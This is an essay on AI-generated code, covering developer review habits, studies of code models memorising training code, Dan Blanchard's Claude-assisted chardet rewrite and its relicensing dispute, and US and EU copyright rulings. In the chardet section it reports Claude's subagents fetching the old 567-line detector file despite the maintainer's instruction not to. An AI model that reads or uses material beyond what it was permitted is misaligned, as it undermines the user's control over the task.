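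Reading code is still common among professionals. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers work with agents. Nine carefully reviewed every change, all while working in areas they knew. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, watched what the program did but didn't necessarily read its code. The group was small, but it suggests that even experts may skip reading when they have the most to learn from it.

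*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026), a survey of 162 vibe coders, found that about 45 per cent of professionals said they always checked the code before using it. Only people with no programming background reported never checking. The same team's earlier review of blogs and articles, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), found less checking. Of 132 accounts of how people checked generated code, 36 per cent described skipping tests and review, another 18 per cent described trusting the code without question, and only 29 per cent described testing or editing by hand. But the team had excluded accounts by experienced developers who reviewed their code critically, so these figures don't represent AI users in general.

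Tests can partly make up for not reading. Hora, Montandon and Petrillo (2026), in *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?*, examined 335 public projects whose creators called them vibe-coded and found test files in 52.8 per cent, compared with 57 per cent in a control group of similar projects. The difference could be due to chance. Small projects often have no tests, whoever writes them. Among the vibe-coded projects created in October and November 2026, the share was 72.2 per cent, perhaps because agents now often write tests as they work. Hora and colleagues did not assess the quality of the tests. If an agent misunderstands what a user wants, its tests can contain the same mistake.

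### What if nobody was going to read the source?

The best argument for generated code is that many programmers never read the libraries they use. The Trio experiment imitated a short tutorial because that is a normal way to learn a new library. Someone who installs dateutil after glancing at its documentation learns very little about parsing dates. She might learn more from a 20-line generated function, which is short enough to read.

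However, she doesn't need to understand dateutil as well as her own function, because its maintainers and other users have already found many of its faults. About 90 per cent of the popular projects Hora and colleagues examined had tests. She has to check a newly generated function herself, and checking it properly requires some of the understanding she hoped to do without.

Models can also help people read code. Borg and colleagues cite an IBM survey of 669 users of its code assistant, in which understanding code was a more common use than generating it. One developer whom Huang and colleagues observed had an agent explain the structure of an unfamiliar program while he did the rewriting himself. *Uncovering Code Insights* (Nevo, Raz and Yorav, 2025) describes a tool built at IBM that explains what a piece of code is for by drawing on the project's pull requests, bug reports and commit messages.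 Developers in a small user study often found the results helpful. A newcomer might never find those discussions on her own, so a tool like this can help her understand the maintainers' reasoning better than reading the source alone would.

Having an assistant doesn't guarantee this kind of learning. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application, first without Copilot and then with it. With Copilot, the students worked faster and passed more tests, but they understood the application no better, even though they had already spent half an hour in its code. After writing code, the students who understood the most went back to look at code 4.7 times as often as the others. In *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe*, Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues (2026) gave ten advanced students a change to make in a 35,000-line program.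 Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without, but with so few people the difference could easily be luck. Nine of the ten got stuck at some point. For those who had it, ChatGPT sometimes helped and sometimes made things worse.

It is also unclear whether newcomers benefit most. *LACY* (2026), which describes a system of guided tours through code, cites research suggesting that AI tools help developers who already know a codebase more than they help newcomers. In METR's first trial, by contrast, developers lost the most time on tasks they knew well. But METR measured speed, and a newcomer can finish a task quickly without learning much about the program.

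### Who can do without the source?

A programmer can often come to understand generated code by asking the model questions, but she can't reliably find out where the code came from that way. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 266 sources, lists the unclear origin of generated code among the risks of vibe coding. Unless the code comes from a library or file that the model can name, she has no licence to read and no maintainer to ask. Generated code is a poor substitute for the original source in this respect, whoever the reader is, although someone writing a script for her own use may not care.

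For the other three benefits, whether generated code is a fair substitute depends on the reader and the job. It is adequate for an experienced programmer working in a field she knows, if she reads it, because she can recognise a bad solution and has less to learn from a good one. It is also adequate for prototypes and small tools whose mistakes are obvious and do little harm. People who can't program lose little by using it for such tools, since they would not have read the source anyway, and they gain a program they couldn't otherwise have had. They should not rely on it to handle other people's money or medical records, because they have no good way to check it.

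For people who are still learning, just pasting in generated code is a poor substitute for reading source. Those who write some of the code themselves and ask the model to explain the rest may learn as much as they would from documentation, and possibly more. Anyone who will maintain a program for years needs to read its code, whether a person or a model wrote it.

Reading good source can also teach a programmer about problems she didn't know to ask about, an advantage that none of these experiments measured. If she has never thought about ambiguous dates, she won't ask a model how to handle them, and its output may not cover them. She would learn about them by reading dateutil's parser.

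## Does a model trained on source code read it or copy it?

Anyone may read free software and then write their own code. Defenders of code models say that training does the same on a larger scale, and for most generated code that is probably right. But models memorize some code well enough to repeat it. They can also reproduce a program's logic in different text, which most checks for copying miss.

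### The argument from reading

A programmer who learns from dateutil and then writes her own parser owes dateutil's authors nothing. One argument is that a model also learns general patterns and uses them to write something new. On this view, nobody should owe the authors anything for the model's output unless it repeats somebody's code.

Some free-software developers add that authors can't forbid training without making their software non-free. NYKevin (2026) argued in *Is it free software?*, posted on the Linux news site LWN in February, that a blanket ban would violate freedoms 1 and 3 because it would stop someone from training a model on a single program and sharing the output under that program's own licence. Another reader, rgmoore, thought that training a model on code was one way of studying it. NYKevin agreed, but said that the freedom belongs to the people who train the model,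 not the model.

They were discussing Remind, a calendar program whose author dislikes AI. In the same thread the author, posting as dskoll (2026), wanted Remind to stay free but objected to "copyleft washing", in which someone passes copyleft code through a model and treats very similar output as free of the licence. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the GPL's conditions apply only to distribution. An author can accept training as study and still insist that any recognisable piece of her code keeps its licence when a model outputs it.

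rgmoore accepted as much, and proposed asking of anything a model does whether it would be infringement if a person did it. A person who types out a large part of someone's program from memory is copying. The reading argument therefore covers a model's output only where the model has done what an honest reader would do.

### How a model differs from a reader

The Stack v2, the training data for the StarCoder2 models, holds about 900 billion tokens, according to *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2025). A person who read five tokens a second, eight hours a day, would need about 17,000 years to finish it. Scale alone doesn't make this copying, since someone who studies a thousand libraries has copied no more than someone who studies one, but authors who invited everyone to study their code were picturing a very different reader, one who would look at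 a few projects and might send back a correction.

Ownership also differs, because a company can copy, rent out or withdraw the parameters that hold what a model has learned, whereas a programmer takes her knowledge with her when she changes jobs. But anyone can download StarCoder2, so this objection applies to closed models and has little to do with whether training is copying.

People also forget where they learned things, so lost attribution is partly a matter of degree. But a programmer who borrowed an idea from dateutil last week can tell a colleague where it came from. Nobody can reliably recover that information from a model's parameters. The lost attribution matters most when the model has memorized the code itself, which researchers can test for.

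### Testing for stored code

Researchers usually test for copying by giving a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checking whether it produces the rest. They call a passage extractable if the model completes it exactly while always choosing the most probable next token. Salerno and his co-authors took 300-token passages from Java files in StarCoder2's training data, gave the model up to 250 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the last 50. The largest StarCoder2 model did so for 54.9 per cent of the passages.

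The 1,000 passages came only from code with more than three duplicates in the training data, and repetition makes memorisation much more likely, so that figure doesn't mean the model has stored half its training data. Licence texts were among the content the model was most likely to have memorised, presumably because they appear at the top of so many files. After further training on 20,000 other Java files, the model recovered only 23.5 per cent of the passages, and licence texts were the most likely to be lost.

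Newer commercial models also recall code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check of whether models had already seen the answers to SWE-bench Verified, a test built from bugs in free-software projects. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per bug, and all three reproduced some of the original fixes or bug reports. Claude quoted a comment from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word, along with the code beneath it. Gemini produced a corrected line from Django, a web framework, when given only the bug's number.

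GPT-5.2 also recalled a Django fix, and OpenAI calls the recall exact. The two added lines do match, but GPT-5.2 put them a few lines too early, where they could lock out users on sites that identify people by email address. These were short fixes from popular, much-discussed projects, so models probably recall ordinary code less often. On a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, no model produced a complete fix word for word.

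### How often does ordinary output match?

Prompting a model to recite its training data may produce far more copied code than a programmer sees in a normal week. *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) instead tested 14 models by having them complete 4,187 Python functions from widely reused free software. The researchers counted a match only if the result was too similar to the original for independent creation to be plausible. To set that threshold, they compared how one model completed functions from its training data with how it completed functions it had never seen. The model could write simple unseen functions almost identically to the originals, so they restricted the test to longer, more complicated functions with comments.

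In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025), Colombo, Mariani and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 7,347 Java methods from copyleft projects, five times each. They measured similarity with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that compares token sequences, and treated anything above 70 per cent as suspicious. When they supplied the rest of the class (the surrounding unit of code) as well as a description, suspicious matches rose about sixfold. This matters for coding agents, which routinely have whole files in context. But surrounding code also makes a missing method easier to work out, so some of the increase may come from inference rather than memory.

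A close match doesn't prove copying from a particular author, either. One example in Colombo and colleagues' paper is a solution to a popular interview puzzle, and it includes the message "Too chaotic", which the puzzle's instructions require. That solution could have appeared in many places in GPT-4's training data.

Both studies tested models from 2023 and 2024, so their rates are out of date for current commercial models. An earlier benchmark, *CodeIPPrompt* (2023), found that every model it covered reproduced licensed code. Colombo and colleagues put its rate for GPT-4 at over 50 per cent, compared with 1.5 to 3.4 per cent in their own tests without surrounding code. The gap suggests that these percentages depend heavily on the prompts and on what counts as a match.

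### The same logic in different text

All these tests look for similar text, so they would mostly miss a model that renamed the variables and reordered the steps but kept the substance. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tested for this by running the code.

The researchers took functions with distinctive logic, such as fixed business rules, from the training data of four open models. They gave each model a function's opening line and some of the code before it, and the model wrote the rest. A coding agent then ran the original and generated versions on about ten inputs. The researchers counted the two as equivalent if at least 80 per cent of the results matched. To distinguish memorisation from coding skill, they gave the same task to an earlier version of each model, saved before it trained on that data. They counted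 a function as memorised only if the later version reproduced it and the earlier one did not.

One original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The later model's code had a different structure but gave the same results on 80 per cent of the inputs, while the earlier model made up unrelated values. Programming skill alone would not lead someone to the original values, so the later model had almost certainly retained them.

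| Test | Models | What counted | Share of functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 14 models of 2024 | Too similar for independent creation | 0–2.2% |
| Colombo and colleagues, description only | GPT-4 | JPlag similarity above 70% | 1.5% on average, 3.4% for the closest of five answers |
| Colombo and colleagues, with the rest of the class | GPT-4 | The same | 9.7% on average, 19.5% for the closest of five |
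| Meeus and colleagues, text | Four open models | Nearly the same text, only after training on it | 0.3–1.0% |
| Meeus and colleagues, behaviour | Four open models | Same behaviour in different text, only after training on it | 0.3–3.4% |

For the largest model, comparing text missed 92.2 per cent of the functions that the behaviour test caught. It also flagged many functions that looked like the original but didn't do the same thing. The later models were also trained on other new data, so some matches may reflect better programming ability rather than memorisation. Larger models memorised more, so the rate for today's biggest models could be higher, though nobody outside the companies that make them can run this test.

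However, memorised logic doesn't always come from one author. The Python functions that the largest model reproduced in altered form had, on average, 83 counterparts in the training data with similar meaning but different text. Functions that it reproduced in neither way had about 14. A model that writes another version of an idea after being trained on 83 is acting much like a programmer who has learned a standard technique. But if all 83 versions contain the same table of values, a model that reproduces the table is still copying the work of whoever compiled it.

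### What filters and licence checks catch

A company can compare output with public code before showing it, and block or label any matches. Figures from Meeus and colleagues can be used to estimate how well this would work. In one of their Python sets, about 197 of every 10,000 generated functions behaved like the original. A text comparison strict enough to raise only 98 false alarms would catch between 51 and 57 of the 197. A language model acting as judge would catch about 134 with the same number of false alarms, but it must be given the right original for comparison.

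Asking a model where its code came from is less reliable than it might seem. When Xu and colleagues found a match, they asked the model for the licence. GPT-4o was right 74 per cent of the time overall and 85 per cent of the time on permissively licensed code. But 84 per cent of the permissive functions in the benchmark carried the Apache licence, so a model that always answered "Apache" might have done about as well. The models rarely identified copyleft licences. Of 435 matches across the 14 models, 25 involved copyleft code, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the right licence for any of them, doing so twice.

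Other tools look for the source after the code is generated. *CodeGenLink* (2025) describes an extension for Copilot that searches the web for similar code and reports its licence, because few of the links that models supply lead to the likely origin. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a search through the training data that shows users the most similar snippets and their authors. This search needs access to the training data, which most companies keep secret. Even with access, the closest match may itself be a copy or have the wrong licence label. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (2025) cites a study that found licence inconsistencies in every training dataset examined.

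### The chardet rewrite

In March 2026 these questions came up over a whole program, chardet, a Python library that guesses which character encoding a text uses so that software can show "é" instead of gibberish. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by translating Mozilla's detector from C++ into Python. It was licensed under the LGPL, a less restrictive version of the GPL that lets any program use a library but requires changed versions of the library to keep the licence. Pilgrim withdrew from the internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has maintained chardet since 2012. People now download it more than 130 million times a month.

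Blanchard had long wanted a permissive licence, because the LGPL had kept chardet out of Python's standard library. He couldn't change the licence alone, since Debian's copyright record for the old code lists Netscape, Mozilla, Pilgrim and another contributor as well as him. The old design was also slow, and his last release to use it had become more accurate only by getting even slower.

So in late February Blanchard had Claude write a replacement. He listed his requirements, including that nothing be based on GPL or LGPL code, started from an empty repository and told Claude not to look at the old source. He reviewed and tested what it produced. The job took five days, where he would have expected months by hand. Version 7.0.0 came out under the MIT licence with the same name and public functions, and by his measurements it was 41 times faster.

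Claude already knew chardet's design well from training when it started the task, but its memory of the code was unreliable. When Blanchard later asked it to describe chardet's internals without looking anything up, it explained in detail how the old code followed each byte through a table of permitted sequences, ruled out encodings that broke the rules, and used character frequencies to choose among the rest. But it got the arrangement of the detectors wrong, left several out, misstated a formula, and invented names for states that the real code only numbers.

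Some old code also entered Claude's context during the work. Blanchard's summary says that subagents, helper processes that Claude starts for side tasks, read old source in three sessions despite his instructions. His own detailed log lists five sessions, and he had asked for some of the reading himself:

- On the first day he blocked Claude's attempts to open the old folder. He then had it fetch a file he had written that sorts encodings by era, which accounts for two sessions.
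- In another session that day he pointed it to two more files, almost entirely his own work, on preparing training text and on which languages use which encodings.
- The next day Claude opened an old file to check the names of function parameters for a speed comparison.
- On 27 February, subagents fetched the whole of the old main detector file, 567 lines, without any request from him.

The last of these was the most serious, because that file includes parts of the Mozilla design. Blanchard admits it was "exactly the kind of exposure" he had wanted to avoid. But Claude had finished the new detection engine two days earlier and was by then adding options for compatibility with older versions. Blanchard, who has published the full transcripts, says the files that did the detecting in old chardet never entered Claude's context.

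### Pilgrim's objection and the clean-room question

Within two days of the release, Pilgrim reappeared to say that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. He wrote that modified LGPL code must stay under the LGPL, and that their claim of a complete rewrite was irrelevant because they had had "ample exposure" to the original. He added that using "a fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights.

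Pilgrim was appealing to the idea of a clean-room rewrite. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, recalls the best-known example, Compaq's 1982 rewrite of the basic software in IBM's personal computer. One team studied IBM's program and wrote a specification. A second team, which had never seen the program, wrote a new one from the specification, so any resemblance to the original could not be due to that team copying it.

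The chardet rewrite had no such separation at any stage. Blanchard wrote the specification after working on the old code for more than a decade, and then reviewed the new code himself. Claude had been trained on chardet and, according to the log, saw parts of it again during the rewrite. In *The Chardet Controversy*, Meeker, a lawyer who specialises in open-source licences, suggests that AI can help by acting as a neutral party between the person who writes the specification and the person who implements it. That might work with a model that had never seen the program, but a model that can describe the program's internals from memory is not neutral in that sense.

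Blanchard concedes that it was not a true clean room. He replied to Pilgrim that the procedure "is a means to an end, not the end itself". Its purpose is to ensure that the new code doesn't derive from the old, and he believed he could show that by measuring the result. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of both the GPL and the LGPL, agreed with him on the main point. In a comment that Willison quotes, Fontana saw no basis for concluding that version 7.0.0 had to carry the LGPL, because nobody had identified any protected material from earlier versions in it. He added that he wouldn't have chosen the MIT licence himself. Meeker thinks Fontana is probably right about copyright, though no court had ruled on a rewrite of this kind when Blanchard published his defence.

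### What low similarity leaves open

Blanchard's main evidence is a JPlag comparison, in which version 7.0.0 has an average similarity of 0.04 per cent to version 6.0.0 and 0.50 per cent to version 1.0. The first figure means less than it seems to because JPlag's average is twice the matching code divided by the combined length of both programs. Version 6.0.0 had about 293,000 lines, mostly automatically generated language tables, and version 7.0.0 has about 4,000. Even if every line of version 7.0.0 had been copied from version 6.0.0, the average would have been only about 3 per cent.

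The same effect appears in Blanchard's own results. Version 6.0.0 scores 3.3 per cent against the version before it, even though the detection code was unchanged and he accepts that it remained under the LGPL. JPlag's maximum similarity, the matching share of the smaller program, is a better guide. It was 80 per cent between 6.0.0 and the version before it, and 1.3 per cent between 6.0.0 and 7.0.0. The matches in the 1.3 per cent are import statements, routine code for reading command-line options, and a false match. The 0.50 per cent score against version 1.0 is also sound, because those two programs are closer in size.

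Blanchard also points out that Git, the system that records changes, attributes no line of the new version to Pilgrim. This is weak evidence, because Git attributes all 3,931 lines to Blanchard even though Claude wrote them.

The new code therefore isn't a textual copy, but a program can derive from another without sharing its text. In *The relicensing of chardet*, Corbet (2026) imagines translating chardet into Lisp, a very different language. A similarity checker would find little in common, yet most people would say that the translation derived from the original. Likewise, in chardet's own history, Pilgrim's Python presumably shared little text with Mozilla's C++, but he still kept its licence.

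Running both programs and comparing their answers can't settle the matter either. The behaviour test that Meeus and colleagues used works for an obscure function with odd values in it, but version 7.0.0 is a replacement for chardet, so it is supposed to give similar answers whether or not the code was copied.

Blanchard's case is stronger on the design, the level between the code's text and its behaviour. The old chardet ran dozens of detectors side by side, each keeping a running score as it read the bytes, and chose the encoding with the highest score. The new version passes the input through 12 steps in order. Each step either identifies the encoding or rules out candidates, and the later steps compare pairs of bytes with statistical tables.

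Some parts of the old program did carry over, including the names of the public functions, tables of equivalent encodings and Blanchard's lists of the encodings each language uses. He regards these as facts, as his own work or as necessary for compatibility, which seems mostly fair. On this evidence, version 7.0.0 looks more like a different program built by someone who knew the old one well than a disguised copy.

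Blanchard supports this by noting that independent detectors from Firefox, Google and IBM use techniques similar to those in the new version, which helps to show that the design didn't have to come from chardet. But those detectors are public code too, and Claude may well have trained on them. If it did, their developers also contributed to the rewrite without being named. Blanchard has since moved chardet to 0BSD, a licence that doesn't even require a notice.

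A more direct test would be to train the same model without chardet, give it Blanchard's instructions and see whether it writes a similar program. Only Anthropic could do that with Claude. The similarity figures can rule out wholesale copying of the text, but they don't measure how much the old program helped Claude write the new one.

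## Does the law treat generated code as a copy of the code behind it?

In the United States, generated code infringes copyright only if it reproduces enough of the original code's protected expression. It isn't enough that the model trained on the original, or that the two programs do the same thing. But American courts have decided little about code models. The best-known case, *Doe v. GitHub*, has gone on since 2022 without a ruling on whether Copilot infringes copyright, because the programmers who sued did not make that claim.

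Someone whose date parser went into a model's training data could bring four kinds of claim:

- **Training:** the company copied her files without permission in order to train the model.
- **Output:** the model wrote out a recognisable part of her parser.
- **Notices:** the company removed her name and licence terms, which US law forbids separately from copying.
- **Contract:** the company accepted the terms of her licence and then broke them.

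A copyright holder who loses one claim can still win another. For example, a model might produce an infringing copy even if the company trained it lawfully.

### Doe v. GitHub

In November 2022 a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex. Their main claim was under Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids anyone to remove an author's name, copyright notice or licence terms from a work if they have reason to know that this will help or hide infringement. The programmers also made several other claims, including fraud and interference with contracts. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of these in May 2023, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*.

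The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that supported the companies, called it notable that the programmers did not claim that the generated code itself infringed copyright (EFF, 2025). There are practical reasons to avoid that claim. American authors must register a work before they can sue for infringement, and few free-software authors do. Fair use is also a defence to infringement, whereas section 1202 doesn't mention it, and each violation of that section carries damages of $2,500 to $25,000.

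Tigar dismissed the notice claim too, because the generated code was not identical to the programmers' own. In September 2024 he let them appeal that point before the rest of the case ended. Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described it as one of the first AI questions to go to an appeals court mid-case.

On 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against the programmers in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026). The three-judge panel, in an opinion by Judge Eric Miller, accepted that they had standing, meaning enough at stake to sue, because there was a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code without attribution. But Section 1202 forbids people to "remove or alter" a notice, and in the panel's view Copilot doesn't take notices off existing copies, because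 it creates new works that never had them.

The programmers lost even though they had given examples of "essentially verbatim" output, because the court took "remove" to mean taking the notice off an existing copy. Someone who writes out a chapter of a novel from memory and leaves off the author's name may well have infringed the copyright, but he has not removed the name, as he would have by tearing out the title page. This reading of "remove" is natural, but it gives authors no remedy under section 1202 when a model repeats their code without their names, unless they can show that someone took the notice off an existing copy.

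Companies may do this when they prepare training data. NVIDIA, for instance, strips licence headers from the repository files it trains on. The programmers' opening brief, *Doe 1 Appellant Brief April 9 2025* (2025), accuses the companies they sued of intentionally removing notices from licensed code. But the panel refused to consider this "input" theory because the programmers had not raised it properly. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reported that they had not given the court enough notice that they wanted to pursue it.

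Another author could still bring an input claim, but she would have to show that the company had reason to know removing the notice would help or hide infringement. If training is fair use, the company can argue there was no infringement to hide, at least until the model repeats her code.

The companies' supporters welcomed the ruling. Mullin, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, called it "a big win" for internet users and programmers (Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said in the full headline of CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) that the court "saves AI training", which is an overstatement because the panel did not decide whether training is lawful. The article is more careful than its headline, and acknowledges that generated code can still lead to liability and that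 close similarity can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice. The programmers had warned in their complaint that identical copies would become more common as models grew, and the ruling does nothing to prevent that.

The two contract claims were not part of the appeal, so they remain with the trial court. The companies can say that they never needed a free licence because fair use already allowed the copying. If so, it is hard to see how they accepted the licence's conditions. The programmers' best answer is probably that anyone who takes code published under a licence accepts its terms, whatever other rights they have. The companies can also argue that federal copyright law overrides a contract claim that merely repeats a copyright claim.

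The day after the Ninth Circuit's ruling in Doe v. GitHub, Anthropic cited it against music publishers who accuse the company of removing notices from song lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). In the same case, Anthropic argues that the user, rather than the company, is responsible when Claude produces lyrics. If courts accept that argument, a programmer who asks an assistant for a parser could be the one liable for copying. A hearing on both sides' fair use motions was due on 21 October 2026.

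### Fair use and the meaning of "substitute"

American judges weigh four factors to decide whether copying without permission is fair. No single factor is decisive, as the law firm Reed Smith notes. The Third Circuit was the first US appeals court to apply them to AI training, in a case about legal research.

ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 sample questions with graded answers. The contractor based many of them on headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. On 29 September 2026 Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves held for the court, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), that using the headnotes this way was not fair use. The middle column below follows the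 account of the ruling in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026).

| Factor | The Third Circuit on ROSS | A company that trains a code model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Against ROSS: both products helped people find relevant law | Can say that a general tool serves a different purpose from any one library, though both supply working code |
| Nature of the original | Slightly for ROSS: headnotes are largely factual | Probably favours the company, because code is functional |
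| Amount copied | Against ROSS: it could have written its questions from free court opinions | Copies whole files, but can argue that a model can't learn from less |
| Effect on the market | Against ROSS: it was building a substitute for Westlaw | In dispute |

ROSS argued that it used the headnotes only for training and never showed them to its customers. The court considered this use "minimally transformative, at best", because the training served a product with the same purpose as Westlaw. It also rejected speed as a justification for using the headnotes: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." A company with a code model might have a better case for necessity, since no obvious stock of uncopyrighted programs could replace everything on GitHub. But BigCode and NVIDIA trained models without copyleft code, so the company would find it hard to argue that it needed copyleft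 code in particular.

Under the fourth factor, a substitute is something people would take instead of the original, so that the copying costs the author sales or licence fees. A hostile review can also reduce a book's sales, but that harm doesn't count, because people don't read the review in place of the book. ROSS was an easy case because it advertised against Westlaw, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

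GitHub's early advertising for Copilot, which told programmers to "stop searching for examples", would help a programmer who wanted to make the same argument. But ROSS and Westlaw were selling to the same customers, whereas dateutil's authors don't sell examples, and a programmer may use generated code in place of their library without costing them any money.

The ruling is therefore only a partial guide to code models. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, noted before the hearing that ROSS's system was not generative, used material with little creativity in it and competed more directly with the original than a chatbot does. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expected the ruling's reasoning to come up in generative-AI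 cases almost immediately. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, thought AI companies had reason to worry (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026).

It is also unclear how much weight the fourth factor, market effect, deserves. The trial judge who ruled against ROSS called it the most important factor. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, objected that the Supreme Court has moved away from ranking the factors, although he thought the finding of market harm might be reasonable on the facts. If market effect comes first, authors who give their work away are at a disadvantage.

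### Two judges on market harm

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on whether companies could train language models on books without permission. Both found the training to be fair use, but they disagreed about market harm.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called training Claude on books highly transformative. The authors who sued had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing copies. They feared that it would help people write a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books, and held that copyright doesn't protect authors from that kind of competition. But he also held that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download millions of books from pirate sites to build a permanent library.

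In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria thought the comparison with schoolchildren was poor, because a model lets one person produce countless competing works in very little time. In his view, a company could harm the market for books by filling it with cheap alternatives, even if none of the model's output resembled any particular book. This theory is known as market dilution. Chhabria expected it to win many cases, but the 13 authors suing Meta had offered hardly any evidence of such harm, so Meta won.

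Both judges also rejected the argument that authors were harmed by losing the fees they could have charged for training. That argument is circular, since authors can demand a fee only if the law already gives them the right to control training.

Anthropic agreed later in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle the piracy claims, so an appeals court is unlikely to review Alsup's view of fair use in that case. The authors suing Meta have asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, arguing that judges have already reached different conclusions, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. Lawyers still regard dilution as an open question, and Law360's *IP Notebook* called it an "unsettled copyright theory" in autumn 2026.

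### What carries over from books to free software

Free-software authors put their code online and invite people to copy it, so a company that downloads a public repository has usually obtained it lawfully. The piracy that cost Anthropic so much is therefore mostly absent here, but a company may still break the licence's conditions by how it later uses the copy.

Lost sales are also hard to prove for a library that costs nothing. But some authors offer a program for free under the GPL and sell a separate licence to companies that want to keep their own code secret. If a model gives those companies an equivalent program, these authors lose customers. For them, the comparison with books is fairly close.

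Authors who don't sell anything may still have an economic interest that courts recognise. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over free software for controlling model trains, a federal appeals court held that an author who charged nothing could enforce attribution and similar terms through copyright law. The judges recognised that authors benefit in other ways, such as by gaining a reputation and receiving improvements from users. The case was about someone who distributed the author's files without following the terms, not fair use, but it undermines the argument that free code has no market value to harm.

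Dilution is harder to apply to software than to novels. A competing date parser takes users from dateutil because it parses dates, and copyright has never protected a program's function. If a person wrote the competing parser, dateutil's developers would have no claim. Under Chhabria's theory, they might have one against a company that copied their code to train a model that can write competing programs, but they would need evidence of harm to dateutil itself. Under current law, I expect most such claims to lose on this factor.

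European Union law has no general fair-use rule. A 2019 directive allows commercial text and data mining, including of computer programs, if the miner has lawful access and the rightholder hasn't reserved the right in a suitable way, such as a machine-readable notice for online material. Authors can therefore opt out, which they can't do under American law. Nobody knows whether an ordinary copyleft licence counts as opting out, since it doesn't mention mining. Even when the mining is lawful, the output can infringe. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised, and held that the mining exception did not cover the copies stored in the models.

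### Why effort doesn't earn copyright

American copyright law gives no weight to the years programmers spent on their code, though many feel that companies owe them something for that effort. The leading case is *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991). Rural, a small telephone company in Kansas, had collected its subscribers' names and numbers and listed them alphabetically in a directory. Feist, which published directories for larger areas, copied the listings without permission, including four false entries that Rural had planted to catch copiers. The Supreme Court still ruled for Feist. It held that copyright protects original expression, not the work of gathering facts, and that an alphabetical list of names lacks even the small amount of creativity the law requires.

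ROSS made a similar argument about Westlaw's headnotes and failed. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reported that Montgomery-Reeves found the necessary "creative spark" in the editors' choices of what to include and how to word it. The threshold is low, and most programs longer than a few lines will meet it.

Meeting it doesn't protect everything in the program. Copyright excludes ideas, methods and facts, and under a doctrine called merger it also excludes wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), by Dave Hansen, argues that the court got merger badly wrong for headnotes, which have to follow the law they summarise. Programmers face a similar constraint when, for example, they test whether a number is prime, because there are only so many sensible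 ways to write the test. A model that writes one has probably copied nothing protected, even if its training data contained the same lines. The inverse square root function that Copilot once wrote out, with the original programmer's comments, is a much stronger case for infringement.

Copyright protects the text of dateutil's parser, but not the discovery that "03/04" is ambiguous or the rule for resolving it. Finding all the odd cases may have taken dateutil's authors far longer than typing the code that handles them. A model can pass on that knowledge in different words without infringing copyright. The authors may have a strong moral claim to some return on the work of finding those cases, but they can't base a copyright claim on it.

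### Can generated code carry a copyleft licence?

American copyright requires a human author, which also affects people who publish generated code. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author. The office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors of the result. People can still own what they add, such as their own edits or a creative arrangement of the generated parts.

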